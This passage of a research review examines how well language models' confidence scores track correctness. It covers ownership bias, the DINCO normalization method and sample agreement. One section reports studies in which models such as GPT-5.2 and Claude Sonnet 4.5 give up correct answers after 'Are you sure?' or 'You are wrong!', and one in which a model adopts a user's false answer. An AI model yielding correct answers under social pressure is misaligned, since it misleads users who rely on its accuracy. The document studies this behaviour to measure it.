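| Its own, when wrong | 81.3% |
| The reference answer | 82.1% |
| Another model's wrong answer | 76.1% |
| The answer to a different question | 18.3% |

These averages come from different sets of questions. For a fairer comparison, Kim and Kang paired the reference answer with a plausible wrong answer to the same question. Over 12,540 pairs, the reference answer scored only 5.6 percentage points higher on average. It scored higher in 32% of pairs, lower in 22%, and the same in 46%. A user who trusted the higher score and guessed at random on ties would pick the right answer 55% of the time.

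The wording of an answer affected its score more than whether it was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the standard form scored 11.4 points higher than the first one listed. When Kim and Kang supplied the first listed form, plausible wrong answers scored 1.9 points higher than correct ones. The standard form was also much more likely to match what the model would have written, so familiar wording may help raise the score.

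The 18.3% average suggests that the models don't accept just any answer, but the off-topic answers were mostly paired with easy questions. The models got 76.5% of those questions right, compared with 23.6% of the questions paired with plausible wrong answers. They may have rejected the off-topic answers because they knew the right ones, which suggestibility also predicts. Supplying both kinds of wrong answer on the same unfamiliar questions would separate the effect of plausibility from that of knowledge.

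In Zhao and colleagues' replacement test, which used the same questions for both kinds of answer, confidence fell almost as sharply for a plausible answer as for an unrelated phrase. This result is hard to reconcile with either plausibility or suggestibility as the main cause, but the test covered only selected cases from one model.

Plausibility and suggestibility could also work together. Reading an answer may raise the score the model gives it, but only if the answer fits the question and nothing the model knows rules it out. If plausibility alone were responsible, the model would have rated the answer just as highly before reading it.

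### Confidence in the model's own answers

Models also give higher confidence scores to answers presented as their own. Chat software labels text as coming from either the user or the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed identical answers in either the user's turn or the assistant's, then asked the models for a confidence score. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

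They used three question sets, MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and also ran MMLU without its answer options. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows the average increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| Question set | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
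|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias and report up to 26% higher confidence, the largest average in the table. Individual models varied more. On MMLU, the gap was 46 points for Qwen3 30B with phrases and 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages. GPT-5.2 also showed the bias on MMLU, with gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

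However, the models hadn't written these answers. On MMLU, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, so at least three of them were not the model's choice. The percentage prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The experiment therefore shows that the apparent author affects confidence, but not how much of the effect comes from the chat markers rather than the word "your".

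Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts an answer that appears in its own turn because it would otherwise have given a different one. This fits the finding in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) that stated confidence predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness.

Ownership bias is compatible with suggestibility. The model read the answer whether it was presented as the model's own or as the user's, so comparing the two versions can't measure the effect of reading it. Ownership bias does count against deference to the user as the main cause of high scores, since deference would raise confidence in the user's answers.

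The results suggest that ownership adds to whatever else is raising the scores. Total confidence across the four options averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and 135% to 243%, still above 100%, when they were in the user's. Ownership may also have raised the scores in Kim and Kang's experiment, because they placed every supplied answer in the assistant's turn.

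As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence score. This needs no training, and on MMLU it lowered calibration error by an average of 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. Only a quarter of the rated options were right, so any method that lowered the scores would tend to reduce this error. The study doesn't report AUROC. Some wrong answers' scores fell from as high as 60% to nearly 0%, but the scores of right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily overall.

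The same study gives evidence that reading a claim isn't always enough to raise a model's confidence in it. The evidence comes from tests of the models' base versions, before instruction tuning. With P(True) on MMLU, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a calibration error of 0.027, and the two base Gemma models had errors of 0.021 and 0.043. Because one option in four is right, errors this small mean that each base model's confidence in a question's four options must have added up to between 83% and 117% on average. The tuned versions rated the same options in the chat format with errors of 0.113, 0.655 and 0.318, respectively.

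Instruction tuning therefore seems to cause much of the inflation in those three models, or to make them more suggestible. The evidence is less clear for the other base models, whose P(True) errors were between 0.13 and 0.19. All six base models also had larger errors with percentages, from 0.17 to 0.52.

### Showing the alternatives together

If models give high confidence scores because they judge one answer in isolation, showing them rival answers should lower those scores. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on SimpleQA, TriviaQA and FaVIQ, the last built from questions people asked when looking for information. Each model first answered freely and stated its confidence. It then chose from four options, the right answer and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini, and stated its confidence again.

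Calibration error fell sharply on SimpleQA, but accuracy also rose because the right answer was always among the options, so even random guessing would get 25% right. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, so the published figures allow a rough estimate of the change in confidence.

| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy, free / options | Calibration error, free / options | Estimated confidence, free / options |
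|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% / 47% | 0.750 / 0.320 | 83% / 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% / 65% | 0.612 / 0.165 | 82% / 82% |
| GPT-4o | 35% / 73% | 0.450 / 0.037 | 80% / 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% / 45% | 0.799 / 0.367 | 85% / 81% |

The estimates ignore refusals, and GPT-4o's average confidence with options could be as low as 70%. Even so, confidence appears to have changed much less than accuracy, which rose by about 40 points. The models became better calibrated mainly because they got more questions right. The options also misled them at times. On FaVIQ, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 776 wrong answers but changed 184 right answers to wrong ones.

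On TriviaQA, showing the answer options raised calibration error from 0.071 to 0.083 for GPT-4o and from 0.025 to 0.048 for GPT-4-turbo. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated confidence on easy questions. This can't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because the model got 95.5% of the questions right. Overconfidence could therefore contribute at most 0.045 to its error of 0.083, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

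Asking about each answer separately gives a confidence score for every answer, whereas Chhikara recorded confidence only in the chosen option. The ownership study offers a closer comparison, since its standard MMLU prompts listed all four options but asked about one at a time. Total confidence across the four options still exceeded 100%, so listing the alternatives doesn't make separate judgements coherent.

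### Do confident models keep their answers?

If a high confidence score reflected firm knowledge, a model should keep its answer when a user questions it. Laban and colleagues found in their 2023 FlipFlop experiment that models often changed their answers. Saadat and Nemzer extended the idea to four newer models in *Certainty robustness* (2026), using 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, they replied in separate conversations with "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" or a request for a confidence score from 1 to 100. The table shows the number of right answers, with the number that the model then abandoned in brackets.

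| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2) | 166 (14) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72) | 114 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9) | 49 (93) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (6) | 77 (14) |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers after "Are you sure?", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% of its right answers after "You are wrong!". How readily a model abandons an answer therefore depends on the wording of the challenge, and the effect differs between models.

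Saadat and Nemzer don't report whether models kept their high-confidence answers more often than the rest, but they do report a score that adds the stated confidence for each right answer and subtracts it for each wrong one. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, so its confidence in right answers must have averaged at least 64. Claude scored 7,876, which implies an average of at least 60. Both models clearly could abandon answers they had given fairly high confidence, though not necessarily those they had rated near 100.

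Gemini kept nearly all its right answers, and Saadat and Nemzer also consider it the best calibrated. But its confidence score was 13,795, and a model with the same accuracy would score 13,800 by giving 100 as its confidence every time. The score is therefore compatible with Gemini giving 100 almost every time, and the fact that it kept its answers doesn't show that its confidence in them was informative.

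As in FlipFlop, the challenges contained no rival answer, which rules out suggestibility as the cause. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of doubt from that of a new claim. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly. It lost 5 correct answers when asked again, 71 when told "I think that's wrong", and 77 when given a plausible wrong answer without any criticism. A claim in the prompt can therefore change a model's answer even when its first answer was right.

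A model can repeat a user's claim even as its confidence score falls. When Qwen2.5-7B switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a challenge that included a false answer, P(True) for its current answer fell by 0.845 on average. When the model had been wrong and stayed wrong, P(True) fell by 0.171. These figures are from an exploratory analysis of one model, and the challenge also told the model that it was mistaken, which could lower P(True) by itself.

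### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would independently vary what the model knows and whether it reads the claim. To control what the model knows, researchers could invent several hundred people, divide them at random into two groups, and train a separate copy of the model on each group's biographies. Each person would then be familiar to only one copy, so differences between questions couldn't explain the result.

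Varying whether the model reads the claim is harder, because asking about a claim normally means stating it. An experiment could instead ask a question that doesn't state the claim, such as "How likely is it that she was born before 1985?" Before the question, the prompt would mention 1980 as a candidate year, 1990 as a candidate year, or no year. The difference between the answers in the 1980 and 1990 versions would measure the effect of the suggestion. A general bias towards "Yes" would affect both versions equally and cancel out.

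The researchers should also ask directly about each candidate year, about an absurd one such as 1650, and about the same year in the user's and the assistant's turn. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Effect of mentioning a year | Direct confidence in a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestibility | Large for unfamiliar people, small for familiar ones | High for unfamiliar people |
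| Lean towards "Yes" | None | High even for absurd years |
| Prior centred on 50% | None | Close to 50% for unfamiliar people |
| Plausibility | None | High for any year that fits, low for absurd ones |
| Ownership | None from a mention in the user's turn | Higher in the assistant's turn |

More than one of these effects may appear, so their sizes matter. If mentioning a year raised confidence by 5 points while direct questions about unfamiliar people produced scores of 95%, suggestibility would be real but explain little of the ceiling. The extra training could itself change a model's stated confidence, so the researchers should also check the result on real people, both familiar and unfamiliar to the original model.

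## Does comparing an answer with its rivals remove the ceiling?

A model may give 100% confidence to its answers to two questions, yet reject every rival answer to one and accept half a dozen rivals to the other. Comparing an answer with its rivals uses that difference to remove nearly all ties between scores, and in most tests it also ranks right answers above wrong ones more often. The benefit is less clear when a researcher can see only the model's text. On hard questions, ranking answers by the probability of their tokens works about as well and takes much less computation.

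The main method of this kind is Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), which Wang and Stengel-Eskin presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It uses the total confidence from their suggestibility experiment to correct the model's confidence in each answer. If a model accepts many incompatible answers to a question, DINCO lowers the model's confidence in all of them. This could work even if something other than suggestibility makes the totals high.

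### How DINCO computes a score

1. Let the model answer the question. This is the main answer.
2. Generate distractors, which are other answers that the model finds plausible.
3. Ask for the model's confidence in the main answer and in each distractor, always in a separate prompt.
4. Give less weight to distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer.
5. Divide the confidence in the main answer by the weighted total, or by 1 if the total is smaller.
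6. Average the result with agreement, the share of sampled answers that match the main one.

The method for step 2 depends on access to the model. With open models, Wang and Stengel-Eskin use beam search on the original question. With commercial models that return some token probabilities, they cut the main answer short, add a different probable token, and ask the model to complete the answer from there. With models that return only text, they ask for a list of guesses. For biographies, they show the model a fact and ask for a similar but false one. An example in the prompt changes Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya.

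The weights in step 4 are the ones from the total-confidence experiment, and the same small model estimates the probabilities in them. For a distractor $c$ in the set $C$, with main answer $c_0$,

$$w_{\text{unique}}(c) = \frac{1}{\sum_{c' \in C} P(c' \text{ entails } c)}, \qquad w_{\text{contra}}(c) = \frac{P(c_0 \text{ contradicts } c) + P(c \text{ contradicts } c_0)}{2}.$$

Every statement entails itself, so a distractor with no duplicates has a uniqueness weight of 1. If it has one exact duplicate, each copy gets a weight of ½, and together they count as one answer.

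The divisor in step 5 is at least 1, so the division can lower a score but never raise it. This minimum applies when the model's scores for its answer and all the rivals add up to less than 100%. If the model gave 30% to its answer and 0% to every rival, dividing by 0.3 would raise the score to 100%. With the minimum, the score stays at 30%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin add agreement between sampled answers because a model can favor one answer when generating and another when judging. They compared ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest on only 592 questions. By default, DINCO uses five distractors and five samples. Rating each distractor takes an extra call to the model, so DINCO needs 32% more computation than measuring agreement across ten samples.

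The separate prompts in step 3 seem important. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also asked models for ten guesses and their probabilities in a single prompt. In six of the seven comparisons on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, this ranked answers worse than the plain P(True) of the main answer. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC was 0.604 with the single prompt and 0.817 with P(True).

### Why divide by the total?

The division follows from an assumption about how suggestibility works. Suppose that a model has a latent confidence $g(c)$ in each claim, which nobody can observe, and that reading the claim multiplies it by some factor $m(c)$:

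$$f(c) = m(c)\,g(c).$$

Now take a set of competing answers of which exactly one is true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that the latent confidences in these answers add up to 1, and that the factor is about the same for all of them because they draw on the same knowledge. If $m$ is the shared factor, then

$$\sum_c f(c) = m \sum_c g(c) = m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g(c) = \frac{f(c)}{\sum_{c'} f(c')}.$$

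The total confidence is therefore an estimate of the factor, and dividing each answer's confidence by it recovers the latent confidence. If a model gave 60% to each of two birth years, and those were the only candidates, the total would be 120%, and dividing by 1.2 would give each year 50%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin don't test the assumption of an equal factor, and one of their examples contradicts it. Stray asterisks raised Qwen3-8B's confidence in one claim about Kalki Koechlin from 7% to 100%. A single claim can have only one latent confidence, so the factor must have been about 14 times as large for one version of the claim as for the other.

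The ceiling itself also breaks the assumption, because when scores reach the maximum, dividing by the total lowers the model's favoured answer too much. Suppose a model's latent confidence is 60% in one answer and 10% in each of four rivals, and suggestibility multiplies every score by 4. The rivals rise to 40% each, but the main answer can't go above 100%. The total is 260%, so the main answer's corrected score is 38%, well below the latent 60%.

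Dividing by the total would lower the main answer's score even more if the bias added to each score instead of multiplying it, as in the Bayesian Sampler that Zhu and Griffiths use to explain incoherent judgements. With ten candidates, two samples and a prior strength of 1, the model turns an underlying probability of 90% into a judgement of 70%, and gives each of the other nine answers about 26%. These scores add up to 3, so dividing by the total leaves the main answer with 23%.

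In that case the total would also be 3 for every question with ten candidates, so dividing by it would shrink all scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. If dividing improves the ranking, the totals must vary between questions in a way related to errors. This relationship is easier to test than the derivation, and it is enough for the method to be useful.

### The cello case

The question about what Carla kept in her cello case in *The Living Daylights* shows the correction at work. Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" with a P(True) of 1.00, and the weighted total over its ten candidates was 5.91. The normalized score is

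$$\frac{1.00}{5.91} = 0.17.$$

"A bomb" and "a stash of drugs" also had a P(True) of 1.00, so they would get 0.17 as well. The division therefore can't help a user choose between the gun and the bomb, but it does help when comparing answers to different questions. For example, an answer to another question with a P(True) of 1.00 but a total of 1.1 would score 0.91 and rank far above the gun instead of tying with it.

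The 0.17 is the score before averaging with agreement. Wang and Stengel-Eskin count the main answer as one of the samples, so with five more samples, agreement is between 1/6 and 1. If the total stayed at 5.91, the final score would be 0.17 if no other sample matched and 0.58 if all five did. (The total would probably be a little lower, because DINCO uses five distractors and this example has nine.)

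The reference answer is "a machine gun", so the method has lowered the score of an arguably correct answer. About one in six answers with a score of 0.17 should be right, so this isn't necessarily a calibration error. A model that is equally confident in "a bomb" may well have been guessing when it answered with the gun. But a user who rejected every answer scoring below 0.5 would lose a usable answer here.

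### Results against unnormalized confidence

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested five open models on TriviaQA and two commercial ones on SimpleQA. They took 1,000 questions from each set but excluded 86 of the SimpleQA questions from all their experiments because Gemini returned no output on them. The table gives calibration error followed by AUROC. "Normalized" is P(True) after the division, without sampling for agreement.

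| Model | P(True) | Normalized | DINCO | Answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (SimpleQA) | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.263 / 0.800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (SimpleQA) | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 | 0.098 / 0.773 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 / 0.862 | 0.194 / 0.880 | 0.065 / 0.863 | 0.113 / 0.792 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.149 / 0.819 |
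| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 | 0.104 / 0.774 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 | 0.243 / 0.764 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 | 0.252 / 0.790 |

The division alone raised AUROC for all seven models, so total confidence carries information about errors. For GPT-4.1, the division accounted for most of the fall in calibration error and more than half of the gain in AUROC. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding agreement accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain in AUROC.

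Neither part of the method always improves calibration. For Qwen3-32B, the division raised calibration error from 0.153 to 0.194. Since it can only lower scores, it must have pushed some of them below the model's accuracy. Adding agreement then brought the error below its original level. For Qwen3-1.7B, normalized confidence was well calibrated, but averaging it with agreement doubled the error.

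The method also works with stated confidence when researchers can use beam search to find distractors. On TriviaQA, DINCO lowered the calibration error of stated confidence by an average of 0.196 for the four smaller open models. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.791 to 0.857. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also gave Qwen3-32B 1,000 questions from BioASQ, a set written for biomedical experts. On these questions, DINCO cut the calibration error of P(True) from 0.255 to 0.071 and raised AUROC slightly, from 0.801 to 0.822.

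P(True) was worse calibrated on biographies, with a calibration error of 0.433 for facts written by Qwen3-8B and 0.527 for those by Gemma 3 4B. DINCO reduced these errors to 0.076 and 0.172. It also raised AUROC from 0.625 to 0.767 for Qwen and from 0.683 to 0.793 for Gemma. Agreement alone ranked the facts about as well, so the comparison with rivals mainly improved calibration.

A reader may care more about which biographies to trust than about single facts. Average P(True) barely correlated with the share of correct facts in a biography (0.07 for Qwen and −0.08 for Gemma). With DINCO, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.72, somewhat higher than for agreement alone (0.47 and 0.63).

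DINCO also removed nearly all the ties. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the share of answer pairs with different scores rose from 0.670 to 0.998, or from 0.605 to 0.984 if differences of 0.001 or less count as ties. This proves little by itself, because adding a tiny random number to each score would also break every tie. Wang and Stengel-Eskin similarly argue that low saturation means little without calibration. DINCO also tended to rank right answers above wrong ones among those with a P(True) of 1, which is better evidence because the original scores could not distinguish between them.

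### Better calibration without better ranking

A score can become much better calibrated without getting any better at finding errors. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a standard way of splitting the Brier score that keeps the two apart:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

If $a$ is the overall accuracy, and $a_k$ and $f_k$ are the accuracy and average confidence in bin $k$, which holds a share $s_k$ of the answers, then

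$$\text{reliability} = \sum_k s_k (f_k - a_k)^2, \quad \text{resolution} = \sum_k s_k (a_k - a)^2, \quad \text{uncertainty} = a(1-a).$$

Reliability measures error, despite its name, so lower is better. Resolution is high when some bins contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. The equation is exact when all the scores within each bin are the same and approximate otherwise.

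Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence score of 100%. A researcher then changes the score to 50% for half of the answers and 70% for the other half. In the second row of this table, the researcher picks the halves at random, so each half has 30 right answers out of 50. In the third row, the 70% half has 35 right answers and the 50% half has 25.

| Scores | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC | Pairs that differ |
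|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% or 70%, at random | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 50% or 70%, with some information | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The random scores are much better calibrated than the original ones, and half of all pairs now have different scores, but AUROC is still at chance. Most of the improvement in calibration comes from lowering the average score from 100% to 60%. Only the third set helps to find errors, yet its Brier score is barely lower than the random set's.

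Some of DINCO's results look like the second row. For Qwen3-32B, DINCO more than halved the calibration error of P(True), while AUROC hardly changed (0.862 and 0.863). For facts in Qwen3-8B's biographies, dividing stated confidence by the total lowered calibration error from 0.327 to 0.181 but also lowered AUROC from 0.749 to 0.693. The GPT-4.1 results on SimpleQA support the method more strongly because ranking also improved substantially.

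Squeezing scores together can also improve calibration. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, applied temperature scaling, a standard adjustment fitted on graded answers, to the confidence of Llama 3.2 3B. This moved every score to between 44% and 56%. Calibration error fell from 0.170 to 0.047, but AUROC stayed at chance. Temperature scaling can't change the order of the scores, but DINCO can, because each question has its own total.

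### What happens without the weights

To find out how much the weights matter, Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed them and counted every distractor fully. This again used Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

| Score | With weights (ECE / AUROC) | Without weights (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized P(True) | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.358 / 0.778 |
| DINCO | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.130 / 0.810 |

Without weights, normalized P(True) did worse on both measures than plain P(True), which had a calibration error of 0.240 and an AUROC of 0.817. Even the full method ranked answers slightly worse than plain P(True). Unweighted division probably did worse because it lowers the scores of correct answers in which the model has high confidence. If beam search finds "York", "York, England" and "the city of York", and all three are correct, a confident model will rightly assign 100% to each, and the division will cut each score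 to 33%.

DINCO therefore depends on a second model that can detect when two answers mean the same thing. The choice of that model made little difference. DINCO's AUROC for Qwen3-8B stayed between 0.865 and 0.879 across four such models.

### Token probability and text-only access

DINCO's strongest competitor on SimpleQA was answer-token probability, which takes a single call. It ranked answers slightly better for both commercial models, with AUROCs of 0.800 against 0.786 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 against 0.762 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither difference was statistically significant, but DINCO did no better despite using more calls.

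DINCO's advantage there was in calibration, and almost all of it came from GPT-4.1, for which its calibration error was 0.174 lower than that of token probability. For Gemini, it was only 0.010 lower. A researcher with some graded answers could probably reduce GPT-4.1's error by rescaling its token probabilities, without changing their ranking, but DINCO is meant for cases where there are no graded answers.

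On TriviaQA, DINCO ranked answers better than token probability did for all five models, by 0.027 to 0.100. Token probability also depends heavily on how an answer is worded, so it suits short answers better than biographies.

A researcher can also use token probabilities to compare rivals without asking the model to judge them. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) takes a list of possible answers, computes how likely the model is to produce each one, and rescales these likelihoods to add up to 1. The confidence score is either the largest share or its margin over the second largest. If three answers have shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, the largest share gives a score of 0.50, while the margin gives only 0.05 because the second answer is almost as likely. The model isn't asked whether a claim is true, so a lean towards "Yes" can't affect the result. However, the method needs a suitable list of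 answers.

The results are weaker when the researcher has only the model's text output. In this setting, Wang and Stengel-Eskin used the model's stated confidence and asked it to list its own distractors.

| SimpleQA (ECE / AUROC) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DINCO with token probabilities | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |
| DINCO with text only | 0.161 / 0.605 | 0.079 / 0.697 |
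| Agreement among ten samples | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |

Text-only DINCO was better calibrated than agreement but clearly worse at ranking. Agreement also needs only text, so agreement alone is the better choice for finding a commercial model's errors when its token probabilities aren't visible.

It isn't clear why the text-only version ranks so poorly. Stated confidence can't be the whole explanation, because it worked well with the open models on TriviaQA. The listed distractors, the harder questions or the models themselves could be responsible. The two versions may also have scored different answers. For the question about the Tunisian mufti, GPT-4.1's main answer was "17 years" in one version and "2" in the other. Wang and Stengel-Eskin don't report unnormalized stated confidence on SimpleQA, so we can't tell from their results whether the division helped there.

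### An independent test

Hedna and colleagues tested both DINCO and a simpler form of normalized P(True) in April 2026. They had an interest in the outcome because they were developing a competing method, which trains the model to state its confidence more accurately. They used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and 500 questions from each of four sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU, ARC (school science) and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

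The simpler form uses no samples and no weights. On multiple-choice questions, it takes the other options as distractors, and elsewhere the model writes four. If $P_a$ is the P(True) of answer $a$, the score is

$$\frac{P_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j P_j^{1/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates, and $\tau$ is a setting that makes the differences between them larger or smaller. With $\tau = 1$, this is plain division by the total. (The formula comes from their appendix. The main text gives another, based on $e^{P/\tau}$, but with four options and $\tau = 3$ it could never exceed 0.32. That is far too low to produce the calibration error of 0.120 they report for a model that was right 65% of the time.)

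Plain division lowered the calibration error of P(True) from 0.161 to 0.083 for Llama 3.2 3B, from 0.369 to 0.180 for Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.248 to 0.161 for Phi 3.5 Mini. This supports the basic idea, but the conditions were favourable. Most of these questions list options that include exactly one right answer, as the derivation requires, and duplicates are rare.

Choosing the best $\tau$ lowered the error for Llama 3.2 3B further, to 0.065, while AUROC rose only from 0.673 to 0.694, so most of the gain was in calibration. The best $\tau$ also depends on the model, and finding it requires graded answers. It was 3 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.7 for Llama 3.2 3B, whose error at $\tau = 3$ was 0.247, worse than with no division. For a fifth model, Qwen2.5-3B, no value of $\tau$ brought the error below that of its stated confidence.

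The next table compares the full DINCO method with stated confidence, which Hedna and colleagues calculated as an average over the probabilities of ten confidence levels.

| Model | Stated confidence (ECE / AUROC) | DINCO (ECE / AUROC) | Accuracy, stated / DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 / 0.510 | 0.101 / 0.762 | 58% / 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 / 0.684 | 0.117 / 0.756 | 64% / 52% |
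| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 / 0.600 | 0.110 / 0.749 | 67% / 56% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 / 0.558 | 0.408 / 0.566 | 52% / 33% |

DINCO improved both calibration and ranking for three of the four models. It also ranked answers better than the competing method for all four, although that method had equal or lower calibration error.

But accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points under DINCO, because Hedna and colleagues used its default setting, which takes the main answer from beam search. The two columns of confidence scores therefore belong to partly different answers, which makes the gain in AUROC harder to interpret. Hedna and colleagues think that keeping the model's usual answer and using beam search only for the distractors could prevent the drop in accuracy.

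DINCO had a much higher calibration error than stated confidence did with Gemma 2 2B. Hedna and colleagues blame the weighting of distractors, which they say doesn't suit this model, but they didn't test that explanation by removing the weights. Wang and Stengel-Eskin didn't have this problem with the newer Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions.

### Questions with several right answers

TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions are meant to have one right answer each, so any real rival counts against the main answer. Many ordinary questions have several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache, where acetaminophen and ibuprofen are both correct. If a model gave each of them 95% and DINCO treated them as contradictory, it would divide each by the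 total of 190%, leaving each with 50%.

Wang and colleagues built a set of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers, and used it to test 15 confidence methods, not including DINCO. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48% to 62%. When the model listed several guesses with their probabilities, its average confidence in the main answer fell from 82% to 57%, because the right answers split the probability between them. With P(True), its average confidence fell only from 79% to 75%.

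DINCO divides P(True) by a total that would include those other right answers, so it could lose this stability. The weights would prevent this if the small model detected that two answers can both be correct. That may be difficult with short answers such as the names of two drugs, which look like rivals unless the question shows that either is correct.

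## Does agreement among repeated samples give a usable confidence score?

Suggestibility is one possible cause of inflated confidence, but it can't raise a score based on agreement among repeated samples, because the model only answers the question and never rates a claim in its prompt. In tests on factual questions, agreement is clearly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. However, for most models it is too high on average, and drawing more samples helps only a little.

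Each sample is a random draw from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. Almost every sample will therefore contain the same answer if that answer has nearly all the probability, but the samples should differ if several answers share it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model may give the right answer, KRAS G12C, in one sample and a wrong one, KRAS G12D, in the next. The paper calls such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations.

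Agreement can detect confabulations, but it gives a high score to an error that the model repeats every time. Scattered answers don't always indicate ignorance either, because a well-informed model may alternate between several right answers.

### Counting matches

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compute agreement from a main answer $c_0$ and $K$ further samples $c_1, \dots, c_K$:

$$f_{\text{agree}}(c_0) = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\mathbf{1}(c_k \text{ matches } c_0).$$

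The sum starts at $k = 0$, so the main answer always counts as one match.

One question in SimpleQA is which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted on. The reference answer is KVOS-TV. Suppose a model's main answer is also KVOS-TV, and five further samples are "KVOS", "KVOS-TV", "KING-TV", "KVOS-TV in Bellingham" and "KIRO-TV". Four of the six answers name the same station, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. With five further samples, the only possible scores are 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1.

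Scores from so few samples are also noisy. If a model has a 90% chance of repeating its main answer, all five further samples will match it 59% of the time. If the chance is 70%, they will all match 17% of the time. Two answers with different probabilities can therefore both get the maximum score by luck.

Counting the main answer as a match also raises low scores. If the model gives its main answer with probability $p$, the expected score with $K$ further samples is $(1 + Kp)/(K+1)$. For $p = 0.2$, the expected score is 0.33 with five further samples, 0.27 with ten and 0.21 with a hundred.

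### Grouping answers by meaning

Comparing exact strings would find only one match among the five television samples, lowering the score from 0.67 to 0.33. The model would look unsure even though it had only varied its wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true.

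A small language model trained to recognize entailment makes this judgement. It reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that the model's judgements were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages.

Entailment can be too strict a test. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. This could matter for SimpleQA, because about a third of its answers are dates, according to Wei and colleagues.

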